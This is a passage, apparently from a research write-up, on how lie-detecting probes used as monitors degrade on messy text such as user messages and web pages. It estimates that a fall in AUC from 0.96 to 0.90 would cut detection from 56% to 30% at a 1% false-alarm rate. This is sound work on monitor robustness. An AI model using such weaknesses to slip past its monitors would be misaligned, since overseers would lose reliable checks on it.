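The challenge applies most directly to probes that judge text the model didn't write, such as claims in users' messages or web pages. This text contains typos, odd phrasing and many languages. The refitted probes of Haller and colleagues were also trained on labelled examples of each edit, which a monitor lacks. But it is still unclear from their slopes how much a typical edit lowers AUC, and even a moderate drop matters at a low false-alarm rate. Under the two-bell-curve model, a fall in AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 would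 cut the share of false statements caught from 56% to 30% at a 1% false-alarm rate.
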